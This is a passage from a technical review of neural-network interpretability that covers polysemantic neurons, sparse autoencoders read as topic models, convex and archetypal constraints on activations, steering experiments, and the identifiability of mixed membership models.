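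Heavy tails would do this in a predictable way. At a half-separation of 3 and a concentration of 6, the overall kurtosis of the activations is about 2.90. If each component had a kurtosis of 4 instead of 3, matching the highest average that Haider and colleagues found, the overall kurtosis would rise to about 2.97. Someone who assumed normal components would have to explain the rise by changing the memberships or the separation. Their answer would be wrong even with billions of activations and tiny error bars. The exact zeros after a ReLU are a worse problem, because a normal distribution can't produce a spike at a single value.

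A researcher studying a network has two options that the simulations did not include, and the first is to choose the inputs. If the neuron averages 4 on texts that are certainly French and not about dogs, the look-alike with a French mean of 4.62 is ruled out, whatever the tails look like. This works only for features the researcher already has in mind, so it can't help discover unknown ones.

The other option is to use more neurons. Dharmawan and Chin expect the ambiguity to weaken when many measurements share one membership, but they have not worked out how fast. Adding neurons as attributes would make the membership a property of the text again, rather than of a single neuron's output.

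### Splitting a neuron by range or by circuit

Haider and colleagues split single neurons by activation size, without using a membership model. Their method, NeuronLens, assigns each concept the range within 2.5 standard deviations of the neuron's mean activation on texts with that label. For the hypothetical neuron with a standard deviation of 0.5, the French range runs from 2.75 to 5.25 and the dog range from 4.75 to 7.25. An activation of 10 is in neither range, while an activation of 5 is in both, and the method doesn't divide it between them.

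Experiments give some causal evidence that the ranges partly separate concepts. Haider and colleagues took the 30% of neurons in a layer of Llama-3.2-3B that responded most to one news topic and set them to zero, either always or only when the activation was in that topic's range. Accuracy on the topic fell by about 93 percentage points in both cases. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points when they zeroed whole neurons and still fell by 48 points when they zeroed only the range. On a different data set with GPT-2, zeroing only the range reduced the drop on other categories from 15 points to 1.5.

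Other work suggests that clean ranges are the exception. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) labels several activation ranges for each unit of an image network. In a manual check of 128 units, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts across their ranges. An earlier study that considered only the highest activations found 31%. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron's concepts as overlapping across its activation range, with less mixing at higher activations. This fits the French and dog example, where the problem is in the middle of the range.

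A neuron's inputs offer more to work with than its output does. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from the idea that a polysemantic neuron responds to each of its features through a different circuit, meaning a different set of neurons in the layers below. For each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most, they compute how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed:

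Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂A/∂Aᵢ

Each contribution is the lower neuron's activation, Aᵢ, times the rate at which the upper neuron's activation, A, changes with Aᵢ. The method then sorts the 100 lists of contributions into clusters, usually two, and treats each cluster as a "virtual neuron". A new image goes to the virtual neuron with the nearest cluster centre.

In image classifiers from the ResNet family, this split the lipstick and wild boar neuron from the first section into its two features. It also produced more visually consistent groups than clustering the images by the activations of the whole layer. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate the reason with a neuron that detects vegetation on the horizon. Two images that activate it can have very different activations across the layer because one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat, though neither object contributes to this neuron. The researchers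 measured consistency with another neural network, CLIP, and say tests with people would still be valuable.

PURE gives each image a hard membership, so a terrier in a hedge maze would have to count as either a terrier or a hedge maze. But the contributions are graded. When a simple ReLU neuron is active, its activation is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. If the French neurons in the layer below contribute 3 and the dog neurons contribute 2, then 60% of an activation of 5 comes from the French neurons. As with the terms of a dictionary, the percentages stop making sense if some contributions are negative.

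One could instead fit a partial membership model to the lists of contributions. Each text would have a separate measurement for every neuron in the layer below, so its membership would not depend on the tails of a single distribution. These measurements would all concern the neuron under study, unlike measurements of the other neurons in its layer. No one seems to have published such a fit. It would need a version of the model that handles contributions of exactly zero, since a lower neuron that is off contributes nothing.

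## Sparse autoencoders derived as topic models

Dividing non-negative coefficients by their total gives shares that sum to one. The French poem about dogs in an earlier example had coefficients of 10 for French, 12 for dogs and 14 for poetry, so its shares are 28%, 33% and 39%. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) defines a topic model in which these shares are memberships, and derives the loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from that model.

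### A topic model for vectors

Their continuous topic model is based on latent Dirichlet allocation, but it generates a vector rather than a list of words. The vectors in their experiments are embeddings, which summarise a whole text or image, though the algebra would be the same for a layer's activations. Each component has a direction dₖ and corresponds to one latent of the SAE. The model generates a vector x in four steps:

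1. Draw a membership vector π from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁ to α_K.
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean ν.
3. For each contribution, draw a component from π, a direction close to that component's dₖ, and a positive strength from a gamma distribution. The contribution is the strength times the direction.
4. Add up the contributions and add some noise.

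Contributions to the activations take the place of words in a mixed membership model. Each contribution comes from a single component, as each word comes from a single topic, but only the sum of the contributions is observable. A neuron's activation can therefore combine contributions from a component for French and a component for dogs.

To reach the SAE loss, Girrbach and Akata assume that contributions from the same component all point in exactly the same direction. They also let the contributions become more numerous and weaker. A gamma distribution has a shape and a rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. The average number of contributions ν goes to infinity while the shape r of each strength goes to zero, so that their product νr approaches a fixed number κ. The rate β stays the same. Gamma variables with the same rate add up to another gamma variable, whose shape is the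 sum of their shapes. In the limit, the total strength from component k is therefore

Sₖ ~ Gamma(κπₖ, β)

The sum of these strengths, s, follows a gamma distribution with shape κ and rate β. The shares Sₖ/s follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters κπ₁ to κπ_K. If κ is large, the shares are close to the memberships, and Girrbach and Akata replace them with π itself. This gives

x = sDπ + noise

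where D is the dictionary, with the directions as its columns. (In the paper's own notation, this is D = sWθ + noise.) They illustrate the limit with simulated documents in three topics. With five contributions per document, the vectors form a clumpy grid, and with 500 they form smooth clouds around their expected positions.

Writing a = sπ turns the equation into x = Da + noise, which is the dictionary model without its baseline. The remaining step is to find the most probable s and π for a given x, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate. This means minimising

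‖x − Da‖²/(2σ²) + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log πₖ

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Setting κ and every αₖ to 1 removes both logarithms. The memberships sum to one, so s is the sum of the coefficients, and what remains is the squared error plus β times that sum. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the usual SAE loss with an L1 penalty of λ = 2σ²β. On this reading, the penalty should be strong if the data are noisy or if strengths are typically small.

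### Memberships with a free scale

The derivation gives SAE coefficients a statistical meaning, as memberships multiplied by a scale that can differ from text to text. Normalising the coefficients would discard that scale. If the French text about dogs were prose rather than a poem, its coefficients for French and dogs could still be 10 and 12, but French's share of the total would rise from 28% to 45% because the poetry coefficient would be gone.

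The shares also depend on the convention that every direction has length one. Halving the length of the French direction would raise French's share of the poem from 28% to 43%, and a unit of French and a unit of poetry may not be equally important to the network.

The free scale s allows additive effects in the topic model because the memberships alone no longer determine a neuron's average activation. The hypothetical neuron averages 4 on French text and 6 on text about dogs, with a baseline of zero and s equal to 1 on both. A text with equal memberships in the two topics has an expected activation of 5s. If its s is 1, the prediction is 5, the same as under partial membership. If its s is 2, the prediction is 10, the same as under the dictionary.

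The model draws the scale s independently of the memberships, so texts with many features should have the same average total as texts with one. If features simply add, texts with more of them should have larger totals instead. Anyone with a trained SAE could test this by comparing the summed coefficients of texts with few and many active latents, provided the SAE lets the number of active latents vary, which a TopK autoencoder does not.

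None of this gives the neuron its own memberships. In the poem example, the neuron's activation of 3 equals 36 times the average of its decoder weights, weighted by the text's shares. Those shares belong to the text, so they are the same for every neuron. A neuron with negative decoder weights still has no sensible percentages of its own.

### Two steps that do not fit together

Girrbach and Akata need κ to be large when they replace the shares Sₖ/s with π, but they set it to 1 to obtain the L1 loss. With κ at 100, a text with equal memberships in French and dogs gets between 40% and 60% of its total strength from French about 95% of the time. With κ at 1, one of the two supplies more than 90% of the strength 41% of the time, so the coefficients would be a poor guide to the memberships that generated them.

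One way to avoid this is to skip the replacement and treat the strengths Sₖ themselves as the coefficients. These are independent gamma variables with shapes κπₖ. An L1 penalty corresponds to independent exponential distributions, which are gammas with shape 1, so κπₖ must equal 1 for every component. Then κ = K and every text has the same membership, 1/K, in every component. This gives the right loss but leaves no differences in membership for a topic model to estimate.

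The other problem concerns the words "most probable". The peak of a probability density depends on the variables used to describe the data. If a quantity follows an exponential distribution, its density is highest at zero, but the density of its logarithm is highest where the quantity equals its mean. Girrbach and Akata find the peak over s and π, whereas an SAE computes a. Changing variables adds a term, because coefficient vectors with a larger total have more room to spread out. With the uniform Dirichlet distribution, the penalty on the coefficients becomes

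βs + (K − κ) log s

If κ is 1, the second term is (K − 1) log s, which falls without limit as s approaches zero, so the most probable coefficients would be zero whatever the text's activations. The term vanishes only if κ = K, which again makes the coefficients independent and exponentially distributed.

Choosing κ = K makes the supposedly free scale s nearly constant when K is large, because its standard deviation, as a fraction of its mean, is 1/√κ. Girrbach and Akata's text SAE has 49,152 latents, so s would vary by only about 0.5% from text to text. Choosing κ = K also doesn't fully justify replacing the shares with π. The approximation is good for a component with a large membership, but for one with a membership of 1/K, the strength still varies by as much as its mean.

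Both points weaken the claim that training with an L1 penalty amounts to fitting this particular topic model, and the latest version of the paper does not address them. The algebra that splits coefficients into a total and shares is unaffected, because it works for any SAE with non-negative coefficients.

### Where the sparsity comes from

The uniform Dirichlet distribution treats every membership vector as equally likely, so it does not favour sparse ones. With 49,152 components, a typical draw has some membership in all of them, and the largest share is about 0.02%. The text SAE uses 32 latents per text on average, so their average share would be about 3%.

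The L1 penalty depends only on the total size of the coefficients, so it is the same for one coefficient of 10 as for ten coefficients of 1. It produces zeros by removing weak features from the single best estimate. Coefficients sampled from the posterior distribution would never be exactly zero.

Girrbach and Akata note that values of αₖ below 1 favour more concentrated memberships. This is true of typical draws, but when the memberships are estimated, the loss term (1 − αₖ) log πₖ goes to minus infinity as πₖ approaches zero. Dropping any one component therefore makes the loss infinitely low, however badly the others fit the data.

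Girrbach and Akata's account of TopK autoencoders handles zeros more naturally because it keeps the number of contributions finite, so a component can contribute nothing by chance. If a text has 32 contributions on average, a component with a membership of 1% is absent with probability e^(−0.32), or about 73%. Finding the best set of active components would require searching every combination, and Girrbach and Akata treat the encoder's choice of a fixed number of latents as an approximation to that search.

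This version also replaces the gamma prior on the active coefficients with a constant. The topic model then contributes little to the loss beyond a limit on the number of active components, which many other models would also justify. This matters for the paper's experiments, which use BatchTopK autoencoders rather than the L1 form.

### Building topics from latents

SAE-TM, their method for turning an SAE into a conventional topic model, starts from an autoencoder trained once on a very large collection. The text version learned from embeddings of 480 million passages from Wikipedia and the web, and reconstructed 78.5% of their variance. The latents have directions but no words, so the method next learns a word distribution for each latent on the data set of interest. Its probability for a word w is

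0.3 p₀(w) + 0.7 Σₖ πₖ pₖ(w)

Here p₀ is a background distribution for common words, pₖ is latent k's word distribution, and πₖ is the latent's share of the text's coefficients. This step is an ordinary mixed membership model with the memberships fixed. Finally, the method clusters latents with similar words until it reaches the desired number of topics.

Girrbach and Akata compared SAE-TM with eight other topic models on news articles (News-20K and DailyMail), film reviews (IMDb), business reviews (Yelp) and tweets. In the intruder test, a language model sees a topic's words plus one from elsewhere and has to pick out the stranger. The diversity score measures how far apart the topics' words are in meaning. Averaging the results for the five data sets gives:

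| Topics | Intruder found: SAE-TM | Intruder found: best other model | Diversity: SAE-TM | Diversity: best other model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 54.3% | 44.6% | 3.68 | 3.87 |
| 100 | 51.5% | 38.5% | 3.64 | 3.79 |
| 200 | 46.6% | 37.6% | 3.61 | 3.76 |
| 300 | 43.5% | 33.4% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 500 | 40.5% | 31.8% | 3.56 | 3.70 |

SAE-TM's topics were clearer on average than its competitors', but slightly less varied than those of TSCTM, the most diverse competitor. The averages somewhat overstate SAE-TM's advantage because CombinedTM, a strong competitor, failed on tweets. On News-20K and Yelp, CombinedTM did better than SAE-TM on the intruder test in seven of ten comparisons, and its topics were also more diverse.

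The results on images were closer. Girrbach and Akata used the image collections CIFAR-100, Food-101 and SUN397, and took the words from machine-written captions. With 50 topics, the average intruder score was 42.6% for SAE-TM and 43.4% for CombinedTM. With 500 topics, SAE-TM led 36.5% to 33.2%. Its diversity was 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than TSCTM's at both topic counts. On a separate rating from 0 to 100 of how well each topic's words belong together, SAE-TM led 85 to 81 with 50 topics and 84 to 74 with 500.

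A topic with coherent words can still describe a particular text poorly. Only 38% of the topics that SAE-TM marked as active in a document were relevant according to a language model, averaged over the five sizes, though the best competitor reached only 29%. This may be partly because a topic can be active with a tiny share, but Girrbach and Akata also acknowledge that activation strength does not always match a topic's importance, which makes it harder to interpret the shares as degrees of membership.

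These experiments show that SAE latents can be used to build good topics, but they are weak evidence for the derivation, since clustering any set of directions that tracked meaning well might produce similar scores. The SAE also benefited from its huge training collection, whereas most competing models learned only from the words of each data set.

### Themes or steerable directions

Girrbach and Akata conclude from the derivation that latents are themes that combine to explain a vector, and are therefore less suitable for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The lay summary of *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* gives this as the reason SAEs sometimes disappoint as "control knobs". Girrbach and Akata cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering.

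The conclusion doesn't follow from the topic model, which describes how activation vectors arise but not the later layers that determine whether changing a vector affects the output. A direction could be both a theme in the data and one that later layers use. Girrbach and Akata ran no steering experiments, and their SAEs decompose embeddings rather than the internal activations of a model that generates text.

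*Model Directions, Not Words* offers a more direct test by building topics from SAE latents and then steering with them. The researchers used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the language model Gemma 2 9B. They removed latents that were very common or whose descriptions concerned things like grammar and formatting, leaving about 8,750. For each document, they counted the tokens on which each latent's activation was above the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations. These counts replaced word counts in three existing topic models, including latent Dirichlet allocation.

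The evaluation used eight document collections, including congressional bills, poems and short Reddit comments. GPT-4.1 was given a document and the topics that two methods had assigned to it, and chose the topics that described it better. The latent-based models beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. On the three hardest collections, their average advantage was equivalent to a win rate of about 75%. Rankings by 68 people on two collections had correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 with GPT-4.1's rankings.

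To steer towards topic k, the researchers added up the directions of all the latents, each weighted by its importance in the topic, and scaled the result to a length of one:

vₖ = Σᵢ βₖᵢdᵢ / ‖Σᵢ βₖᵢdᵢ‖

Here βₖᵢ is the weight of latent i in topic k. They then set the activations' component along vₖ to a chosen value at every token and in every layer. When they used a topic about immigration law, the model continued the prompt "A text about" with a passage on temporary residents of the United States.

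In each trial, a language model chose the most relevant of ten texts, five steered at different strengths and five unsteered. A random choice would pick a steered text half of the time. For the version based on latent Dirichlet allocation, the share of trials in which the model chose a steered text ranged from 84% on the Reddit comments to 99% on the bills. The next table shows which strengths produced the chosen steered texts. It also gives the perplexity of the texts, which is higher when the unsteered model assigns them lower probability.

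| Steering strength | Share of wins | Perplexity across the eight collections |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (five texts together) | 8.2% | 6.2–6.3 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 6.3–6.5 |
| 20 | 8.4% | 6.6–7.2 |
| 30 | 17.9% | 7.5–8.9 |
| 40 | 28.0% | 8.6–11.6 |
| 50 | 34.5% | 11.0–20.1 |

The researchers describe the perplexities as close to the baseline. That is fair at the lower strengths, but about 80% of the wins came at strengths of 30 or more, and at 50 the perplexity was roughly two to three times the baseline. Perplexity naturally rises somewhat when a text moves to a specialised subject, so the increase alone does not prove that the writing got worse. The trials did not include any other steering method, so they show that sums of latent directions can steer a model, but not that they do so better than the simple baselines in AxBench.

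Girrbach and Akata also measured how much steering raised the probability of documents on the topic relative to other documents, which is more informative about single latents. Vectors built from all of a topic's latents had a larger effect than vectors built from its top one, five or ten. This supports their view that latents work best in combination. But a topic such as immigration law is broader than any one latent, so a single latent was bound to be at a disadvantage. A fairer test would use each latent to steer towards its own narrower concept and compare the result with a simple baseline at the same perplexity.

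Evidence from other kinds of model suggests that whether a latent can be used for steering varies between latents and between training methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* reports that a TopK latent could correlate strongly with a biological concept without giving control over it. Ordered SAEs, which arrange their latents in a hierarchy, reliably identified latents that could steer the model, but their activation patterns were harder to interpret. Latents from text embeddings can also be used for steering. In *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders*, Ye, O'Neill and colleagues used them to steer a search engine's results rather than a model's writing.

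## Membership-like constraints on a layer's activations

A text can be in French and about dogs, and being more about dogs doesn't make it less French. But if half of a text's words are Italian, at most half can be French. Similarly, an image patch cannot be at the far left and the far right at once. Weights that sum to one suit alternatives like these, and a network presumably represents some features that exclude each other and many that do not.

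### What each constraint forbids

Take the earlier neuron with a baseline of 0, to which French adds 4 and dogs add 6. A model of the layer can restrict its weights in several ways:

| Constraint on the weights | Activations it allows | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Convex (non-negative, summing to one) | Weighted averages of the components | Strengthening one component without weakening another |
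| Non-negative | Sums of components at any strength | Subtracting a component |
| Sparse and non-negative | Sums of a few components | Subtracting a component, or using many at once |
| Convex within groups, additive across them | One weighted average from each active group, added together | Having two members of a group at full strength |

If the components are a French text about trains and an English text about dogs, convex weights keep the neuron's activation between 4 and 6. Weights that only have to be non-negative allow the correct activation of 10 for a French text about dogs, but they also allow a text to be both fully French and fully Italian.

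Groups avoid both problems. If French and English form one group, with contributions of 4 and 0, and dogs and trains form another, with contributions of 6 and 0, then a French text about dogs gets 4 + 6 = 10, and a text about dogs that is half in French gets 2 + 6 = 8. Groups also need fewer components. For five languages and 20 subjects, two groups need 25, while a single convex set needs 100 to have one for each combination.

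### One set of convex weights

On its own, the convex constraint rules out very little. Components at 0 and 100 can reproduce any activation between them. An activation of 10 puts a 10% weight on the upper component, but that weight doesn't show whether the input involves French or dogs. In a layer of m neurons, m + 1 components placed far enough out can enclose every activation. The constraint matters only if there are few components or if they have to resemble real data. Archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994, requires components to resemble real data. Each data point is a convex combination of archetypes, and each archetype is itself a convex combination of data points.

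A related method describes activations by regions. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of factor analysers to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using up to 32,000 components and 100 million activations per fit. Each component of this ordinary mixture model has a centre and, in their version, ten directions along which its members vary. Every activation gets a weight for each component, and the weights sum to one, but each weight is the probability that the activation belongs entirely to that component, not the share of the activation that comes from it.

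The centres are still useful for testing whether a concept is better described as a place than as a direction. To steer the model, the researchers moved an activation x part of the way towards a centre μ:

new activation = (1 − α)x + αμ

With α between 0 and 1, the edit cannot overshoot the centre, whereas adding a direction has no such limit. On a score that combined fluency with closeness to the intended concept, the median for centres was about twice that for SAE latents in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one Llama layer. Prompting did better than both. The comparison changed both the learned components and the type of edit, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from steering towards a point.

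A second test, which concerned exclusive alternatives more directly, measured how well each method could isolate and change a fact inside the model, such as a city's continent or language. In Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7% on continents and 64.0% on languages, against 71.7% and 58.9% for SAEs. Using the centres alone gave almost the same scores. On multiple-choice questions, where the fact to change was the answer's position, using only the centres cut the score from 80% to 39%. Answer positions exclude each other just as continents do, so evidently not every set of exclusive alternatives has its own regions in a network.

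### Non-negative weights

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation keeps the ban on subtracting components but drops the fixed total. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to the neurons of a language model's MLP layers, the layers that transform each token's vector separately. If Aᵢₜ is the activation of neuron i on token t, the model is

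Aᵢₜ ≈ Zᵢ₁Y₁ₜ + … + ZᵢₖYₖₜ

The coefficients Y cannot be negative, but the neuron weights Z can, so a feature may lower a neuron's activation. Barez and colleagues point out that if Z also had to be non-negative, the method could not handle the negative activations of many networks without preprocessing that may distort them. The method also sets all but the largest weights in each feature to zero, so each feature involves few neurons. For a polysemantic neuron i, row i of Z shows which features it takes part in, and Y shows the tokens on which each feature is present.

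To test steering, the researchers had Llama and Gemma continue the words "I think that" while they amplified one of 100 features. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations for each, and kept the best result. A language model scored the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the feature's description. In every layer tested, the factorisation scored higher than both a public SAE and a small SAE trained on the same data with the same number of features. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept.

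The result favours building features from groups of neurons, but it is not evidence for non-negative coefficients, because the SAEs' coefficients were also non-negative. It also does not show that the method can handle superposition, because the experiments used fewer than 500 features for layers with thousands of neurons. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at large scale are still scarce.

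In a smaller experiment on GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. The days therefore act as competing alternatives, as they would in a group with convex weights, although the factorisation did not require this. A model with seven unrelated coefficients could fit the same activations but would not capture this relationship.

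### Sparse weights and directions made from data

An archetypal SAE applies the convex constraint to the dictionary instead of the coefficients. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a convex combination of real activations:

dⱼ = Wⱼ₁c₁ + … + Wⱼₙcₙ

The weights W are non-negative and sum to one for each direction. The points c₁ to cₙ are the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations, which keeps the number of weights manageable. A relaxed version lets each direction move a small distance away from its weighted combination of these points. The coefficients remain sparse and non-negative, but their sum is not fixed.

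The constraint rules out directions unlike anything in the data. If a neuron's recorded activations are never negative, none of the directions can have a negative weight for that neuron. This would exclude features like the poetry latent in the earlier example, which lowered the neuron's activation. The researchers standardised the activations first, so a negative weight in their experiments meant only a below-average activation.

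The main purpose was to make dictionaries reproducible, since ordinary SAEs can learn different directions when only the random seed changes. The researchers trained each method four times and matched up the directions from different runs. Stability is the average cosine similarity between matched directions, where 1 means identical. These are the results for the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 directions and 90% of coefficients at zero:

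| Method | Variance reconstructed | Stability |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Convex factorisation also builds its directions from averages of data, so that constraint alone doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction. The relaxed archetypal SAE was as stable as the two factorisations and reconstructed almost as much variance as the best SAE. Part of its stability may come from a common starting point. In the published pseudocode, every direction starts at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary.

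Stable directions can also be consistently wrong, so a test with known answers is more informative. The researchers made collages of four objects drawn from a set of nine to 20, and checked whether some latent indicated the presence of each object. On DINOv2, the strict archetypal SAE was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the TopK SAE and 83.0% for semi-nonnegative factorisation. The two lower scores are weaker than they look because, if every object is equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with 20.

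This is good evidence for anchoring directions in data, but it provides little evidence about whether coefficients should have a fixed total, because every collage contained exactly four objects.

### Convex within groups, additive across them

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that activations combine both kinds of weight. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each of several sets. A patch of an image might be a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. Each group contributes a convex combination of its archetypes, and the contributions add:

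x = Σ_g (z_g₁a_g₁ + z_g₂a_g₂ + …)

The outer sum runs over the few groups g active on this input. The vectors a_g₁, a_g₂, … are the group's archetypes, and the weights z_g₁, z_g₂, … are non-negative and sum to one within the group.

With only one group, the hypothesis is archetypal analysis without the rule that archetypes must be averages of data. At the other extreme, if each group has two archetypes (zero and a feature's direction at its greatest strength), the result is an ordinary dictionary whose coefficients have an upper limit. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with additive features, but it adds that their strengths are bounded and that some features come in larger groups whose members compete.

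The argument for this structure starts from attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on. These weights are positive and sum to one, so the head's output is a convex combination of those tokens' "value" vectors. A layer has several heads. It multiplies each head's output by a matrix and adds the results.

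Suppose two attention heads contribute to a neuron. The first contributes 4 when all its attention is on French tokens and 0 when all of it is on other tokens. The second contributes 6 when all its attention is on tokens about dogs and 0 when all of it is on other tokens. If the first head puts 75% of its attention on French tokens and the second puts 50% on tokens about dogs, each contributes 3, for a total of 6. The second head can shift more attention to tokens about dogs without reducing the contribution from French tokens.

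Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that the output of several attention heads always lies in such a sum of convex sets. They also show that multiplying by a matrix or adding a constant moves the archetypes but leaves the weights unchanged. But the archetypes in the proof are the value vectors, which change with the input, while the hypothesis requires the same archetypes for every input. The proof also covers only the output of attention, before the network adds it to the residual stream and an MLP layer transforms the result. It makes the structure plausible but doesn't show that a trained layer has, for example, a fixed group for languages.

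### Evidence from DINOv2

The researchers looked for such groups in DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. It divides an image into 256 patches and represents each one by a vector of 768 numbers. In the early layers, a linear classifier can recover a patch's exact location almost perfectly. By the last layers, information about location has shrunk to about two dimensions, whereas representing 256 locations as unrelated alternatives would take up to 255 dimensions. This is consistent with the hypothesis if each patch lies somewhere between left and right and somewhere between top and bottom, which would make two groups whose contributions add. Two ordinary coordinates would also explain the finding.

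An SAE with 32,000 latents represented this structure awkwardly. Three of its latents, for left, right and bottom, were active across the whole data set, although the SAE used only eight latents per patch. Some other latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. Because an SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, it needs two latents for each contrast. A group with two archetypes would represent the contrast directly and prevent both archetypes from being at full strength at once.

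Three further tests offer weaker support than the researchers suggest:

- Straight lines between the vectors of two patches quickly moved away from real activations, while paths through neighbouring patches stayed close. Such paths pass through real activations by construction. And a sum of convex sets is itself convex, so if activations filled the sum, straight lines would stay inside it. The hypothesis can accommodate the result if different inputs activate different groups.
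- With as few as ten archetypes per image, archetypal analysis reconstructed the patches better than the SAE. But it could choose new archetypes for each image, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all of them. A fairer comparison would be with principal component analysis on the same image. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so nine principal components would give the lowest error possible, and any gap would be the cost of requiring convex weights.
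- After clustering, the archetypes formed blocks that tended to be active together. Clustering tends to bring out blocks in any such table, and the SAE's latents showed no clear clusters of this kind.

None of these tests shows that activations are sums of contributions from several convex groups, the distinctive part of the hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and observational, and note that it comes from one model and that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They do not claim to have identified the groups or the heads behind them. They suggest also using attention weights and earlier layers, because a layer's activations alone do not determine the groups even if the hypothesis is true.

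### Groups of beliefs in small transformers

Artificial data let researchers know the groups in advance. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each combination of their outputs appeared as a single token, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. To predict the next token, a network must track the state of each process. For three of the processes, this means tracking the probability of each of three hidden states. Because these probabilities sum to one, they vary in only two dimensions, and their possible values form a triangle. The other two processes have a more general kind of state that also varies in two dimensions.

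A network that tracked every combination of states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in activations, compared with the 135 predicted for tracking combinations. The processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. When the researchers replaced some tokens at random, which made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still began with about ten dimensions, but used more later in training if the noise was heavy.

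These networks come close to the last row of the table of constraints, with convex weights inside a group and addition across groups. There is also evidence that they use the weights. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting agents and found a separate set of probabilities for each agent's hidden state. When they replaced one agent's probabilities with those from another sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one implied by the new probabilities. Replacing them partially gave intermediate predictions. Some other processes were harder to steer, and merging the agents' actions into coarser categories could break the separation.

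The weights in both experiments are probabilities of a hidden state, not partial memberships. In a language model, the weight on French might similarly be 60% after an ambiguous opening and 100% a few words later.

Suppose a text alternates unpredictably between languages and 60% of its words are French. However much of the text a model has read, its best prediction is a 60% chance that the next word is French. That probability equals the text's membership in French under a mixed membership model of its words, so a network trained to predict the next word would have a reason to represent the membership. An experimenter could test for this by extending both mixed texts and texts in one language, and checking whether the neuron's activation settles at its French level or stays at an intermediate one.

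## When memberships are uniquely determined

To infer a text's membership in dogs from a neuron's activation, a researcher has to know the neuron's level on purely French text and on text purely about dogs. An activation of 5 implies a membership of one half if those levels are 4 and 6, but five sixths if they are 0 and 6. Usually the researcher has to estimate both the levels and the memberships from the same data, and several combinations may fit equally well. A model is identifiable if only one combination gives the best fit, apart from relabelling the components. Gu and colleagues warn that estimates from an unidentifiable model have no meaningful interpretation, however well they fit.

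### Components and memberships need separate definitions

Under the usual definition, population identifiability, a mixed membership model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines the component distributions and the distribution of memberships across the population. The definition does not require the data to determine the membership of any particular text, because the model averages over all possible membership vectors.

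Suppose a researcher knows both of those distributions exactly. A text has ten attributes, each of which draws its own component, and seven of them take their dog level. The chance of exactly seven is 27% if the text is 70% about dogs, and still 12% if it is 50% about dogs. Collecting more texts would not determine this text's memberships, because every text has its own membership vector.

Chen and Gu (2023), in *A Spectral Method for Identifiable Grade of Membership Analysis with Binary Responses*, therefore introduced a second definition, expectation identifiability. It treats the memberships as fixed unknown numbers and replaces each observation with its expected value. For N data points and J attributes, these values form a table

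R₀ = ΠΘᵀ

Each row of Π is one data point's membership vector, and each column of Θ is a component's profile, which lists its average value for every attribute. The model is identifiable in this sense if only one pair of Π and Θ produces R₀. Real data are noisy, but the definition is still useful when there are many data points and many attributes relative to the number of components, because the observed table is then close enough to R₀.

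Chen and Gu worked with yes-or-no answers. Qing applies the same conditions to vectors of continuous measurements, which are closer to a layer's activations.

### The rescaling problem

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0 on French text and 10 on text about dogs, and every text in the collection has a membership in dogs between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected activations then run from 2 to 8. Component means of 2 and 8 give exactly the same expected activations if the memberships run from 0 to 1. Wider means also work:

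| Expected activation | Membership in dogs, means 0 and 10 | Membership in dogs, means 2 and 8 | Membership in dogs, means −5 and 15 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |
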